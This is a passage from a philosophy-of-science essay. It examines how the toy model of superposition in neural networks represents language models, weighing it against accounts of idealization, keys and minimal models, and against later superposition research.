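Frigg and Nguyen call their alternative DEKI, after its four conditions: denotation, exemplification, keying-up and imputation. They define a model as an object together with an interpretation, which pairs properties of the object with properties from the domain of interest. The economists Phillips and Newlyn modeled an economy with a machine of pipes and tanks by interpreting the flow of water as the flow of money. In the superposition model, each input number is interpreted as the strength of a feature in a text, and the corresponding column of W as that feature's direction.

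*Denotation* requires the toy model's hidden layer to refer to a layer in language models, and its parts may refer to parts of that layer. Some parts can fail to refer, because if a feature of a language model has no single direction, there is none for a column of W to refer to.

*Exemplification.* A paint swatch has a shape and a weight, but in a paint shop it is a sample only of its colour. Similarly, the toy model is a sample of how its features are arranged at a given sparsity, not of the software that trained it. For some of their smallest networks with a hidden ReLU, Elhage and colleagues trained 1,000 versions of each and displayed the one with the lowest loss. Those pictures exemplify the best of 1,000 solutions, whereas developers can't afford to train a frontier model 1,000 times and keep the best.

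*Keying-up.* A key translates the exemplified properties into properties that the target might have. Take the result with five features and two dimensions, in which each feature is active 20% of the time and the network stores four of them as two opposite pairs. One possible key is:

| In the toy network | In language models |
|---|---|
| Two hidden dimensions | All the dimensions of one layer's activations |
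| Five features, each active 20% of the time | Many more features than dimensions, most of them rarely active |
| Two features in exactly opposite directions | Some features in directions that overlap |
| A ReLU that removes negative outputs | A later step that removes small errors |
| The arrangement that training produced | An arrangement that training tends to produce unless something prevents it |

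Applied to the result, this key gives the following claim: *if a layer of a language model has many more features to represent than it has dimensions, most of them are rarely active, and a later step can remove small errors, then training tends to store some of them in overlapping directions.*

In *imputation*, the user ascribes this property to language models. If the ascription is false, the toy model still represents language models, but inaccurately.

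Other keys would turn the same result into different claims. A literal key carries the geometry over unchanged, giving the claim that language models store features in opposite pairs. A key of intermediate strength might give the claim that features which rarely occur in the same text have directions that point away from each other more often than chance would predict. Researchers could test this by measuring the angles between directions, if they could first find the features. Elhage and colleagues in effect decline to use the literal key when they suggest that the geometry is partly a quirk of the toy model.

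Nguyen and Frigg describe one general way to justify a key, which they illustrate with a car jumping over a half-open bridge. The model leaves out air resistance. As air resistance shrinks towards zero, the car's path approaches the path in the model, so a car that meets little resistance lands close to the landing point in the model. They call a key justified this way a limit key, and it fails if the behaviour changes abruptly at the limit.

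In the superposition model, the best arrangement of two features in one dimension changes abruptly at the 4/7 threshold, although the lowest achievable loss does not. Someone who knew only roughly how often the features were active could estimate the loss quite well and still be completely wrong about the arrangement. This is a reason to carry over claims about geometry more cautiously than claims about loss.

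In practice, one also can't take the limit for every idealization. Nguyen and Frigg concede this even for the model of the car, which also treats the car as a perfect sphere. With the car, people can rely instead on their knowledge of forces and on the long success of mechanical models, but toy networks have no comparable record of success.

Khalifa, Millson and Risjord reject DEKI's starting point, denotation, and explain representation entirely through the inferences people draw from model to target. In *Smugglers of reference*, Sartori examines whether their account really does without denotation. An inferential account would avoid the awkward question of what the toy model's input list refers to, but its users would still need to know which inferences to draw, which is as hard as choosing a key.

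### Accuracy at the cost of precision

Nguyen (2019) argues in *It's not a game* that toy models can be accurate in the same way as complex ones if people interpret them appropriately, and that they give up precision for generality. Nguyen applies this to Schelling's model of segregation, in which the board ends up segregated almost regardless of how it starts. Nguyen concludes from the model that a real city whose residents have weak preferences about their neighbours' skin colour has "a susceptibility towards global segregation" (quoted in Verreault-Julien 2023, *Toy models, dispositions, and the power to explain*).

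In *Do ML models represent their targets?*, Sullivan notes that Nguyen takes what is inevitable in the model as something the target is only susceptible to, and replaces a specific claim with a less specific one. Sullivan also describes how Nguyen compares an ordinary photograph of Barack Obama with a colour-inverted copy. The copy looks much less like Obama, but a viewer who knows about the inversion can learn the same things from it. On this view, a model can distort its target without misrepresenting it.

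The key for opposite pairs translates exact opposites into overlapping directions, and what the network did into what training tends to do. The resulting claim may well be true of language models, but it rules out much less than the literal claim. A language model with no opposite pairs would refute the literal claim, but even one with no superposition might not refute the weaker claim, because something may have prevented the tendency from taking effect.

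Reutlinger and colleagues object to treating Schelling's result as a tendency of real cities. A law of free fall is informative about a falling leaf because we know how air resistance combines with gravity, but nobody knows how a tendency towards segregation combines with incomes or housing policy. The superposition model has the same problem, since nobody has a law for how a pressure towards superposition combines with attention heads and correlated features. Nguyen answers that a city can be susceptible to segregation even if something else overrides it.

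Verreault-Julien thinks this answer defends the model's accuracy but not its power to explain what actually happened. A glass in protective packaging is still fragile, but fragility that never shows can't explain anything that happens to the glass. Similarly, a language model might have a real tendency towards superposition while its polysemantic neurons came from something else. I think this is right about superposition, and it applies most strongly to the weakest keys, because claims that are mostly about what *would* happen give us little information about any particular network.

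### Choosing a key afterwards

If users may weaken a claim until it fits, almost any toy model can count as accurate. For example, the version of the toy without a ReLU never uses superposition. A key that allows such weakening could turn this result into the claim that language models are susceptible to giving each of their most important features its own dimension, which is probably also true. Two toys with opposite results would then both count as accurate, and neither would give anyone a reason to expect superposition in a language model.

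DEKI doesn't prevent this by itself. Nguyen and Frigg describe the key as a blank for the model's users to fill in, and they say that users have to establish separately whether an imputed claim is true. Their shipbuilding example suggests what a well-supported key looks like. The Victorian engineer William Froude took planks of different lengths, with surfaces that included varnish, wax, tin foil and bare wood, and dragged them through a tank in Torquay. From these tests he derived a formula for friction in which resistance grows with speed to the power 1.825. A shipbuilder who applies the formula to a new ship isn't free to adjust the exponent until the answer looks right.

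Users of the superposition model could accept similar constraints by writing down the key before examining the language model and looking for separate evidence for each line of it. For the line about rare features, they would need to measure how rare the features are. For the line about removing small errors, they would need to look for the step that removes them.

They should also apply the same key to every result. The line about the ReLU then changes how the two toys compare. The toy without a ReLU yields the claim that a layer won't use superposition if no later step removes the errors. This is compatible with the claim from the original toy, and together the two claims predict where superposition should and shouldn't appear.

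A user who applies the key consistently also risks being wrong. In the toy, features that occur together can have nearly perpendicular directions even when the network as a whole is in superposition. The same key implies that features which often occur in the same texts should interfere little with one another. Elhage and colleagues point out that if this held in real networks, researchers could treat some groups of inputs as free of superposition and analyse them with standard statistical methods. If measurements showed heavy interference instead, the user would need to give a reason for keeping the key for opposite pairs but dropping it for this result.

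Intermediate systems offer another check. In *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?*, the researcher who blogs as kindxiaoming recommends building a path from the toy model to the real one and moving along it gradually. If the two models behave differently, the behavior must change somewhere along the path, sharply or smoothly, and finding that change would show which lines of the key fail.

### The toy model of the toy model

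The superposition model is both a set of equations and a collection of trained networks. The equations specify an abstract structure that people can study with algebra, like the sphere in the bridge jump. Researchers experiment on the trained networks, as a shipbuilder does on a model ship in a tank.

Elhage and colleagues call their theoretical phase diagram a "toy model of the toy model". Its target is the set of trained networks, and its key is that training will find the arrangement with the lowest calculated loss. They could check this key directly by training networks for every point on the diagram.

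Even so, for two features in one dimension, the calculation omitted the arrangement that McGrath later found. For three features in two dimensions, Elhage and colleagues compared four arrangements and chose not to consider the one in which all three features share the space, which forms a triangle when they are equally important. Triangles appear in their larger trained networks. These omissions were easy to find because the toy model, unlike a frontier model, is small and takes little effort to examine.

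A formula can be accurate about the trained toy networks without representing language models at all. Nguyen and Frigg see no good reason to assume that representation is transitive, meaning that if A represents B and B represents C, then A represents C. Applying the formula to language models requires a second key, with its own support.

### Useful work without a target

Joshua Luczak argues in *More Talk About Toy Models* that toy models don't represent actual systems or collections of systems, although scientists use them to reason about such systems. The main example in his *Talk about toy models* is the Kac ring, a circle of black and white balls that all move one place at each step and change colour when they pass marked places. A ring that starts all white typically drifts towards an even mixture, although its rule is reversible and the starting state eventually returns. Without having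 to resemble any physical system, the model helps people understand how irreversible behaviour could come from reversible laws.

Luczak and Lena Zuchowski have also studied the toy models of the physicists Paul and Tatiana Ehrenfest. According to a summary from Singapore Management University, the Ehrenfests used an urn model mainly as a simple counterexample to Ernst Zermelo's objection to Ludwig Boltzmann's account of the second law of thermodynamics. A counterexample doesn't need a target, because it only has to be a case in which a general claim fails.

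The superposition model also refutes a claim of impossibility. Elhage and colleagues first asked whether a neural network can represent more features than it has neurons, because if it couldn't, people could dismiss the superposition hypothesis. Experience with linear models suggested that it couldn't. But the toy network stored five features in two dimensions. Because it is itself a neural network, this result refuted the general claim that no network can represent more features than it has dimensions, without needing a key to translate the result to another system.

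Some defenders of the Kac ring think Luczak concedes too much. *The Kac Ring or the Art of Making Idealisations* argues that each of the ring's idealizations helps it represent the general properties of irreversible behaviour. On that view, the model's target is a phenomenon, so it doesn't matter that no physical ring exists.

The model user's intentions may decide some of these cases. Luczak (2023), in *Toys as tools for good science*, discusses how such intentions bear on whether a model represents anything. Elhage and colleagues started their project to understand neurons in larger models, then found the toy networks surprisingly interesting in their own right. They need no target beyond a toy network to describe the shapes that features form in it. But they also propose that the networks people use in practice are noisily simulating larger ones. Here they are using the toy to represent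 the networks used in practice, so they need a key.

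## Removing idealizations or keeping several incompatible models

The toy model of superposition leaves out some properties of language models (Aristotelian idealization) and distorts others (Galilean idealization). To decide whether anyone should correct the falsehoods later, we need to know why the modeller introduced them, since this distinction doesn't settle the question.

### Aims and justifications

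Michael Weisberg distinguishes three kinds of idealization by their aim and justification. *Hypothetical Pattern Idealization and Explanatory Models* (Rohwer and Rice, 2013) summarizes his scheme and proposes a fourth kind.

Weisberg uses "Galilean idealization" in a narrower sense, to mean simplifying a problem because it is currently too hard, with the aim of correcting the simplification later. Galileo, for example, wanted to know how bodies fall without resistance. He had no vacuum, so he studied the least resistant medium he could find and assumed that bodies would fall in much the same way in a vacuum. The justification is practical, and it lapses once people can handle the harder problem.

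Weisberg took this idea from the philosopher Ernan McMullin, whose main example was Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom. Bohr treated the nucleus as infinitely heavy and ignored relativity. *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* (Luo and Chua, 2026) recounts how Arnold Sommerfeld then added relativistic corrections. The new model predicted fine details of hydrogen's spectrum and reduced to Bohr's when the electron moved slowly compared with light. Replacing an idealized assumption with a more realistic one is called de-idealization. McMullin thought theory should be able to determine how this is done, but interpretability has no comparable theory.

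Minimalist idealization keeps only the causes that make a difference to a phenomenon, so nobody needs to reverse it.

In multiple-models idealization, scientists build several models with incompatible assumptions and don't expect any of them to turn out best. The US National Weather Service does this because it gets better forecasts from three inconsistent models than from one. The ecologist Richard Levins gave the classic argument for the practice in 1966. Modellers want models that are general, realistic and precise, but have to give up some of one to get more of the others. A fisheries model may predict the catch in one lake precisely and realistically, but apply nowhere else. Simple equations for predators and prey are general and precise, but leave out most of what happens to real animals. Levins preferred to give up precision and predict only whether a quantity would rise or fall. Since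 every model contains falsehoods, he put more trust in a result when several models with different assumptions agreed on it.

Rohwer and Rice's fourth kind, *hypothetical pattern idealization*, comes from evolutionary biology. Animals of the same species often show restraint when they fight, which biologists used to explain as good for the species. John Maynard Smith and George Price asked whether selection acting on individuals could also produce restraint. In their Hawk–Dove game, a Hawk fights until it is injured or its opponent retreats, and a Dove makes threats but retreats if attacked. The winner gains V, and an injured animal loses C, which is larger than V. Two Hawks average (V − C)/2 each, which is a loss, and two Doves average V/2. When a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk gains V and the Dove gets nothing. The two strategies do equally well when a share V/C of the population are Hawks,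 so if C is twice V, the population settles at half Hawks.

Maynard Smith and Price's model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually and pairs off at random. Rohwer and Rice argue that removing these assumptions wouldn't help, because the model was meant to show that individual selection could lead to restraint in a wide variety of populations, not to describe the causes in any actual one. They call such a model explanatory but not an explanation, because it gives people true beliefs that bear on why animals show restraint without describing what made any of them do so.

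The superposition model fits this description when researchers use it to show that a network can store more features than it has dimensions. More realistic features wouldn't improve that demonstration. But Elhage and colleagues also suggest that the networks people use in practice are simulating larger ones. That is a claim about actual networks, so it matters whether the results hold under more realistic assumptions.

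### Relaxing the assumptions of the superposition model

Two of the seven assumptions listed earlier, that there are more features than dimensions (assumption 2) and that features are sparse (assumption 3), are better described as conditions for superposition than as simplifications. Researchers can vary both without rebuilding the model, and superposition goes away when features are common or when each can have its own dimension. These two assumptions therefore don't need correcting in the toy model, but researchers do need to find out whether language models meet them. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, consider it an open question whether even a significant fraction of the features in real networks are sparse.

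The even spread of feature values (assumption 4) matters less. When features are either present or absent, the threshold at which superposition becomes worthwhile is lower but still exists. Unequal importance (assumption 6) isn't necessary either, since the 400-feature networks that produced the pentagons and tetrahedra had equally important features. Hänni and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that earlier models needed features of declining importance.

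Relaxing independence (assumption 5) had a much larger effect. Elhage and colleagues had already tried making pairs of features occur together. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) took their correlations from real text. They chose the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out words such as prepositions. For each block of 20 lines or paragraphs, they made a list of 10,000 zeros and ones that recorded which of these words appeared in it. They then trained the network from the original toy model to compress and restore these lists. The words were the features, so the researchers still knew all of them in advance (assumption 1).

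In the original model, interference is an error that the network has to keep small or filter out, but it can help when features are correlated. Suppose two features always have the same value x and share one dimension, each with a weight of 1/√2. Each output is then x/2 + x/2 = x, which is correct even though half of it comes from the other feature. If the features are independent, the same weights give McGrath's "confused feature" regime, in which the network can't distinguish the two.

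Prieto and colleagues show that this holds more generally. If n features vary together so closely that m dimensions capture all their variation, a network with m dimensions can restore every feature without a ReLU. The squares of its weights then add up to m. In a network that stores the features separately and filters out the interference, they add up to about n, which is larger. Weight decay, a common part of training that penalizes large weights, therefore favours layouts that use correlations.

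The first test used 12 artificial features correlated in a cycle, like the months of the year. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged them in a circle. With six to ten, it arranged them in opposite pairs, as in the original toy model, and with 12 it gave each feature its own dimension. In the text experiment, a network with 1,000 dimensions put the names of the months in a circle, with "Christmas" pointing in roughly the same direction as "December". A network with 200 dimensions grouped words by meaning. The groups were weaker with 800 dimensions but returned with weight decay.

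Other researchers had already found circles of months and clusters of related features in language models, and the original toy model explained neither. The new result also casts doubt on Elhage and colleagues' suggestion that some groups of inputs might be effectively free of superposition. That suggestion depends on features that occur together having perpendicular directions, but in the text networks, words that occur together have overlapping directions when dimensions are scarce or weight decay is strong. Language models also have correlated features, and their training usually includes weight decay, so relying on the suggestion would be risky.

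All these models keep assumption 7, that every feature has a single direction. Even in the circle of months, each month has its own.

The original networks also had an unlimited supply of new training examples, which no language model has. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network on a fixed set of examples. The data had 10,000 equally important features, each active once in a thousand examples on average, and the network usually had only two hidden dimensions. With few training examples, the feature directions looked disordered, but the hidden activations of the examples formed a regular polygon with one corner per example. The network had stored data points in superposition instead of features. With many examples, it stored five features as a pentagon and largely ignored the other 9,995. Between these extremes,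 the layout was hard to interpret, and the error on new data rose before it fell, a pattern known as double descent.

Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher who replicated the work, found that networks switched to storing features once each feature had appeared about ten times in the training data. His networks switched at about 20,000 examples, compared with 5,000 in the original, and neither he nor the original team could find out why. In another experiment, one example appeared five times in a set of 30,000, and the network stored it alongside four features, in the place where a fifth would normally have gone. If language models do something similar with repeated text, some of their directions may represent particular passages rather than general properties of text. Henighan and colleagues leave open whether their account applies to real models.

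### From storing features to computing with them

Hänni and colleagues replaced storage with a simple computation. The network receives a list of features, each either present or absent, and has to output whether both features in each pair are present. A neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) does this for one pair, since it gives 1 if both features are present and 0 otherwise. But with 1,000 features, this method would need 499,500 neurons, one for each pair.

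Their design uses far fewer neurons. It connects each neuron to a random subset of the features and subtracts 1 from the total. For example, a neuron connected to features 1, 4 and 7 gives 1 when features 1 and 4 are present, but also when 4 and 7 are. Averaging all the neurons connected to both 1 and 4 shows whether both are present. Few of these neurons are also connected to 7, so feature 7 has little effect on the average, as long as few features are present at once. For a given accuracy, the number of neurons has to grow only about as fast as a power of the logarithm of the number of features. If the inputs are also in superposition, it has to grow roughly with the square root of the number of features.

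Errors build up when such layers are stacked, so Hänni and colleagues add layers that reduce the errors. With these added layers, a deep network with d neurons per layer can emulate a logical circuit about d^1.5 wide. Adler and Shavit proved a limit to such savings in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*. For a broad class of problems, computing m′ features in superposition takes at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons.

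A design shows what weights could do, but not whether training will find those weights. Hänni and colleagues partly address this by proving that a wide enough layer with random weights already represents all the pairs, in the sense that someone can read each one off with a suitable weighted sum. But this also means that a researcher's probe may find a combination of features that the network never uses.

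In 2025 the 50-neuron network described earlier, with its 100 features, seemed to be the missing trained example of computation in superposition. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced its surprisingly low loss to a connection that carried the input past the neurons and slightly mixed the features. The network was in effect learning ReLU(x) + Mx, where M is the matrix that describes the mixing. The improvement in loss grew with the size of M, and the neurons had mostly learned the 50 strongest directions in M. The low loss therefore probably came from this accidental mixing rather than from computation in superposition.

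Without the mixing, the network handled all 100 features only if researchers also replaced squared error with a higher power of the error. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* analyzes the version trained on the fourth power. Each feature activates a "codeword" of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. When the researchers moved one feature's hidden activations to a second feature's codeword, the strongest output was always the second feature's. They then built a copy with the same codewords but only three adjustable numbers. Its loss was 1.13 times the trained network's, compared with 28 times for a network that computed only half the features.

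This looks a lot like Hänni and colleagues' random subsets, although their proofs concern features that are only present or absent. The result depends on using squared error, an assumption that had seemed harmless. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, found a similarly sharp contrast between squared and fourth-power error in networks with up to 400 neurons. Language models are trained on neither, since their loss depends on the probability they assign to the actual next token, so we can't tell from these experiments which solution they would learn.

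### Several models at once

The superposition models coexist with other simplified models of neural networks. Models of training dynamics follow the weights as they change, for instance to explain why a network memorizes its examples before it generalizes. Studies of feature geometry, such as that of Prieto and colleagues, concern how the directions are arranged. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, treats learning as statistical inference. In its simplest form, it scores each kind of solution by

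N × L + λ log N

where N is the number of training examples, L is the average loss and λ measures the solution's complexity. λ is smaller when more of the neighbouring weight settings do nearly as well. The solution with the lowest score is the most probable. A simple but slightly inaccurate solution can therefore win when there are few examples, and lose to a more complex one when there are many.

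These toy models could be a case of multiple-models idealization, but only if their assumptions conflict. Many of them differ only in scope, so their results can all be accepted without contradiction. The original toy model describes training with unlimited data, and Henighan and colleagues describe what happens with less. Interference is purely harmful when features are independent but can be useful when they are correlated. Prieto and colleagues show that a single network can use correlations where they help and a ReLU to remove the remaining errors.

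The models conflict over what determines the final weights. The theoretical phase diagram assumes that training finds the layout with the lowest loss. Singular learning theory assumes that the weights are drawn at random, with better-fitting settings more likely. Models of training dynamics assume that the weights move downhill in loss from their starting point and may end at a different layout. These assumptions can't all be exactly true of the same training run. The difference matters for Bal's networks with a dimension for every feature, which appeared to use superposition only early in training. The lowest-loss assumption was right about the finished networks but didn't account for this early stage.

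Researchers can reasonably keep both assumptions for different purposes, as Weisberg describes. But the Weather Service can compare its forecasts with the next day's weather, so it has evidence that three models work better than one. Interpretability researchers have no comparable record for their combinations of toy models.

Having several models also guards against reading too much into one of them. *Double Descent Demystified* reproduces double descent in ordinary linear regression, which fits a weighted sum of the inputs to the data. The error on new data spikes only when three factors are present together. Since this happens without a ReLU or a hidden layer, seeing double descent in a language model doesn't show that the model has been storing data points in superposition.

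Levins's trade-off also describes some of these researchers' choices. The original toy model is general and gives exact numbers, but is unrealistic. Prieto and colleagues used more realistic data, which tied their results to the words of particular text collections. Hänni and colleagues prove results for a very wide range of circuits, but only about how fast the number of neurons has to grow, so we can't use them to calculate how many neurons a particular layer would need. They also give up much realism, so Levins's reason for sacrificing precision doesn't really apply to them.

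### What counts as removing an idealization

On Weisberg's reading, Galilean idealization ultimately aims at a complete representation of the target. Tarja Knuuttila and Mary Morgan object that scientists rarely begin with a complete description and simplify it, so they have no simplifying steps to reverse. Angela Potochnik also objects, arguing that scientists leave many idealizations in place permanently and put little effort into controlling their influence.

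Luo and Chua agree that nobody can return to a complete description, since even the best theories in physics are idealized. They conclude that requiring scientists to reverse their idealizations fully is too strict, and that scientists can still check them in weaker ways. Sommerfeld's model of the atom was also idealized, since its proton had no internal structure, but it still gave physicists a reason to trust Bohr's. A modeller has to show that the idealized model is close enough, for the purpose at hand, to something we have independent reason to think is more realistic. Luo and Chua distinguish several ways of doing this, and interpretability researchers have used some much more than others.

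*Intra-model de-idealization* varies a parameter within one family of models. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, leaves out the size of molecules and the forces between them. The van der Waals equation adds a parameter for each, and becomes the ideal gas law as both go to zero. From this, physicists know that the simpler law is safe to use at low pressure and high temperature. Researchers have done a lot of this with the superposition model, varying the sparsity and importance of features, the number of dimensions and the amount of data. But Luo and Chua note that the procedure fails when results don't converge as the parameter changes. In the 50-neuron network, a loss exponent of 2.5 spreads the error evenly over all the features, while an exponent of 2 leaves half of them out. Such experiments can show where a result stops holding, but not that the idealization is harmless.

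*Inter-model de-idealization* means looking for the same feature of interest in a different and more realistic family of models. The first models of black holes assumed perfect symmetry, and many physicists suspected that the singularities inside them were a product of that assumption. Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking then proved that singularities arise under much more general conditions. Interpretability research has begun to do something similar, finding overlapping directions in the original networks, in the networks trained on Wikipedia words and in the codewords of the 50-neuron network. However, only the Wikipedia networks are clearly more realistic than the originals, and only in their data. A loss that uses fourth powers is no closer to a language model's loss than one that uses squares.

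Luo and Chua also allow comparisons across domains. Some physicists argue that gravitational waves carry energy because their equations and their effects on detectors resemble those of electromagnetic waves, which certainly carry energy. The closest comparison in superposition research is between feature directions and electrons that repel one another on a sphere. Only the mathematics is similar, so the comparison gives no reason to expect the same shapes in language models.

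*Measurement de-idealization* compares a series of refined models with measurements. Newton's theory at first seemed to predict only half the observed rate at which the Moon's orbit turns. Alexis Clairaut then carried the calculation a step further and accounted for the rest. Luo and Chua emphasize that the mismatch keeps shrinking as the model improves, and that its pattern indicates what to improve. Prieto and colleagues took one such step. Language models contained clusters and circles that the original toy model didn't predict, and adding realistic correlations produced them. But only the general shapes agree, and there is no measured number for later refinements to approach.

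Borobia and colleagues supply such a number. If F features share d dimensions and someone reads each of them with a weighted sum, the average squared interference can't be lower than

(F − d) / (d(F − 1))

For five features in two dimensions, this minimum is 0.375, which a regular pentagon achieves. Random directions came within 0.05% of the minimum at the sizes the researchers tested, so closeness to it does not by itself show that training has found an efficient arrangement. The researchers then examined 40 sets of directions from released models. Of these, 24 came from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to reconstruct a model's activations from a few candidate features in a large learned list. The other 16 were weight matrices from a language model.

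All 40 sparse autoencoders had more interference than random directions, from about 0.6% to 20% above the minimum. Sparse autoencoders trained in the same way on a copy of a language model with random weights stayed within 0.7% of the minimum, so the excess seems to come from what the language model had learned. It doesn't match toy networks whose identical features spread evenly through the available space. To complete the procedure, researchers would have to refine a toy model until it predicted the excess, then test it on other language models. Even then, the directions in a sparse autoencoder are only estimates of a language model's features.

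### A toy model as complicated as the network

One can also object to adding realism at all. Unlike physicists, who have no complete description of an atom, researchers with a language model's weights already have a complete description of its computation, but they can't understand it. If they removed every idealization from a toy network, they would be back to the language model and understand it no better.

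A good reply from Luo and Chua's account is that a more realistic model can justify a simpler one without replacing it, just as people kept using the ideal gas law after van der Waals published a more realistic equation. The Wikipedia network, with its 10,000 words, is too large to follow by hand, but it helps researchers judge when they can rely on the much easier calculation with two independent features.

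This works only if researchers can tell fairly easily when the simple model applies. So far, the results have depended on correlations, the number of dimensions, weight decay, the amount of training data, repeated examples and the loss. A researcher would need to know each of these for a language model before applying the simple model to it, and the list may well grow. The list would be much shorter if most of a network's details did not affect the behaviour in question, as defenders of minimal models argue is true of some physical systems.

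## Minimal models and universality classes

A toy model needs no correction if the details it leaves out make no difference to the behaviour in question. Philosophers have two accounts of how such a model explains, and both use the term "minimal model". Michael Strevens and Michael Weisberg hold that a minimal model explains by being accurate about the few factors that make a difference. Batterman and Rice (2014), in *Minimal Model Explanations*, hold that a model can explain even if it looks nothing like its target, provided someone shows why a whole class of systems, including the model and its target, behaves the same way at large scales. Physicists call such a class a universality class.

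On Strevens's account, interpretability researchers would have to find out which factors produce superposition in a language model and check that the toy model represents those factors correctly. On Batterman and Rice's account, they would have to show that the many differences between the toy model and the language model don't matter.

### Keeping what makes a difference

The ideal gas law fits the first account, since the molecular volumes and forces it leaves out hardly matter at low pressure. On Strevens's view, such omissions are even useful, because they indicate which parts of the world make no difference to what the model explains.

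This view would require that superposition in language models depend on a shortage of dimensions, rare features, and a later step that removes small errors, and not on anything the toy model distorts. At least one distortion matters for some purposes, since realistic correlations between features change how a network arranges them.

Rice (2020), in *Universality and Modeling Limiting Behaviors*, objects that scientists often explain things with models that distort factors they know to be important. In Murray Eden's 1961 model of biological growth, a cluster starts as one occupied site on a grid and grows by filling a random empty site next to an occupied one. The cells are identical and never die or move, but scientists have also used the model for epidemics, forest fires and the growth of cities. Rice explains this by saying that the Eden model belongs to a universality class that also contains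 many real growth processes, so its large clusters have the same statistics as theirs. Rice thinks this can justify using the model even if nobody has explained why the class exists. But membership in the class only justifies inferences from the model to the target, and doesn't provide a complete explanation.

### The lattice gas and real fluids

Batterman and Rice's main example is the lattice gas automaton, a very crude simulation of a fluid. Its particles move on a hexagonal grid, one place per step, in one of six directions. If particles collide and their momenta cancel, their directions turn by 60°. With thousands of particles and steps, the flow averaged over neighbouring places closely resembles that of a real fluid. In a simulated pipe, for example, the momentum forms a parabola from wall to wall, as it does in smoothly flowing water.

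Real molecules don't sit on a grid, so the success of this simulation needs explaining. Batterman and Rice appeal to renormalization, which removes small-scale detail from a description while preserving large-scale behaviour. Povich (2016), in *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation*, describes a version that the physicist Leo Kadanoff devised for grids of "spins" that point up or down. Each step divides the grid into blocks of four spins and replaces each block with a single spin, which points the way most of the four did. If the block is evenly split, the choice is random. The step ends by shrinking the new grid to the old spacing. Repeating this step brings some systems that start out very different to the same fixed point, a state that further steps leave unchanged. All the systems that arrive at one fixed point form a universality class.

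A calculation with random numbers shows how details can disappear in this way. Take a long list of independent random numbers with an average of 0 and a variance (average square) of 1, and replace each pair x, y with

(x + y)/√2

Dividing by √2 keeps the variance at 1, much as shrinking the grid keeps its spacing constant. Each step also divides the distribution's skewness, a measure of its lopsidedness, by √2 and halves its excess kurtosis, which measures how far the tails depart from those of a bell curve. After ten steps each number combines 1,024 of the originals, and the excess kurtosis is about a thousandth of what it was. The bell curve doesn't change, so it is a fixed point. Coin tosses and dice rolls, suitably scaled, both converge to it and so belong to the same class, which excludes distributions with such frequent extreme values that their variance is infinite.

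For fluids, the analysis picks out three shared features. Particles influence only their near neighbours (locality), the number of particles and their total momentum stay constant (conservation), and the fluid behaves alike in every direction (symmetry). Batterman and Rice argue that listing these features doesn't yet explain why the lattice gas is informative about water. For that, one has to answer three questions:

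1. Why are these features necessary for the behaviour?
2. Why are the remaining details, which the model omits or distorts, irrelevant?
3. Why do such different systems have these features in common?

They think renormalization answers the second question by eliminating the irrelevant details, and that it answers the other two as a by-product.

### Lange, McKenna and Povich

Marc Lange raised three objections to Batterman and Rice's account in 2015. One is that the lattice gas and water are just two members of the same class. If shared membership let the lattice gas explain water, it should also let water explain the lattice gas, but scientists don't explain simple models by citing complicated real systems. McKenna, in *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*, replies that Lange has mistaken what Batterman and Rice want to explain, which is a pattern across many systems. The demonstration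 that the systems form a class explains this pattern. Neither the model nor any single fluid explains it, so there is no asymmetry to account for.

Lange also argues that being carried to a given fixed point under renormalization is a feature that the model shares with its target. If so, Batterman and Rice hold a version of the view they reject, that models explain through common features. McKenna is willing to call this a common feature, but points out that it explains only together with an account of how renormalization removes a system's irrelevant details.

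Lange also objects that an explanation can be complete even if it prompts further questions. Someone who explains a fluid's behaviour by a symmetry doesn't have to explain the symmetry. McKenna replies that until someone answers the three questions, the match between the lattice gas and water could be a helpful coincidence, and engineers wouldn't know how far to rely on it.

Povich agrees with Lange that the three questions are unnecessary, and adds that renormalization can't answer them by itself, because it shows that certain details are irrelevant but not why. For example, the cerebellum seems to be irrelevant to consciousness even though it contains more neurons than the cerebral cortex, but knowing that it's irrelevant doesn't explain why. A referee suggested to Povich that for the lattice gas, showing that details are irrelevant and showing why might be the same, and Povich concedes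 that the distinction is blurry there. The calculation with random numbers supports the referee's suggestion, since it gives the exact rate at which skewness shrinks and it's hard to see what reason it leaves out.

Povich's criticism is more convincing for the third question. The calculation doesn't explain why coins and dice have a finite variance. Similarly, renormalization doesn't explain why water behaves the same in every direction while some liquid crystals, with their rod-shaped molecules, do not. People had to study the liquids to find that out.

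Apples, tomatoes and bowling balls all roll down a ramp because they are roughly spherical, and Povich argues that this is a good explanation even if nobody can say why all three are spherical. If every explanation had to account for the facts it used, nearly all would fail. Povich concludes that minimal models explain by accurately representing the features a behaviour depends on. Scientists use renormalization to discover those features and show that the others don't matter.

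This dispute makes only a limited difference to what one can conclude from a toy network, because both sides need someone to show that the remaining differences are irrelevant. They disagree only about whether showing this is part of the explanation or a way of finding it. McKenna's reply about patterns matters more. If it is right, a minimal model of superposition might explain why many language models improve with size in the same way, but it wouldn't explain why a particular neuron in GPT-2 Small responds to several unrelated features.

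### A scaling law from overlapping directions

The way language models improve with size is a pattern of the right sort. Their loss falls roughly as a power law, in proportion to 1/mᵃ, where m is some measure of size and a is a fixed exponent. If a is 1, doubling m halves the loss. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) uses a version of the toy model of superposition to investigate where this pattern comes from, with m as the width, the number of hidden dimensions.

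They gave the network up to 10,240 features, some more frequent than others, and used weight decay to control the amount of superposition. With ordinary weight decay, the network represented only the most frequent features, a regime they call weak superposition. To produce strong superposition, they reversed the weight decay so that it pushed the length of every feature's vector towards 1, and the network then represented all the features.

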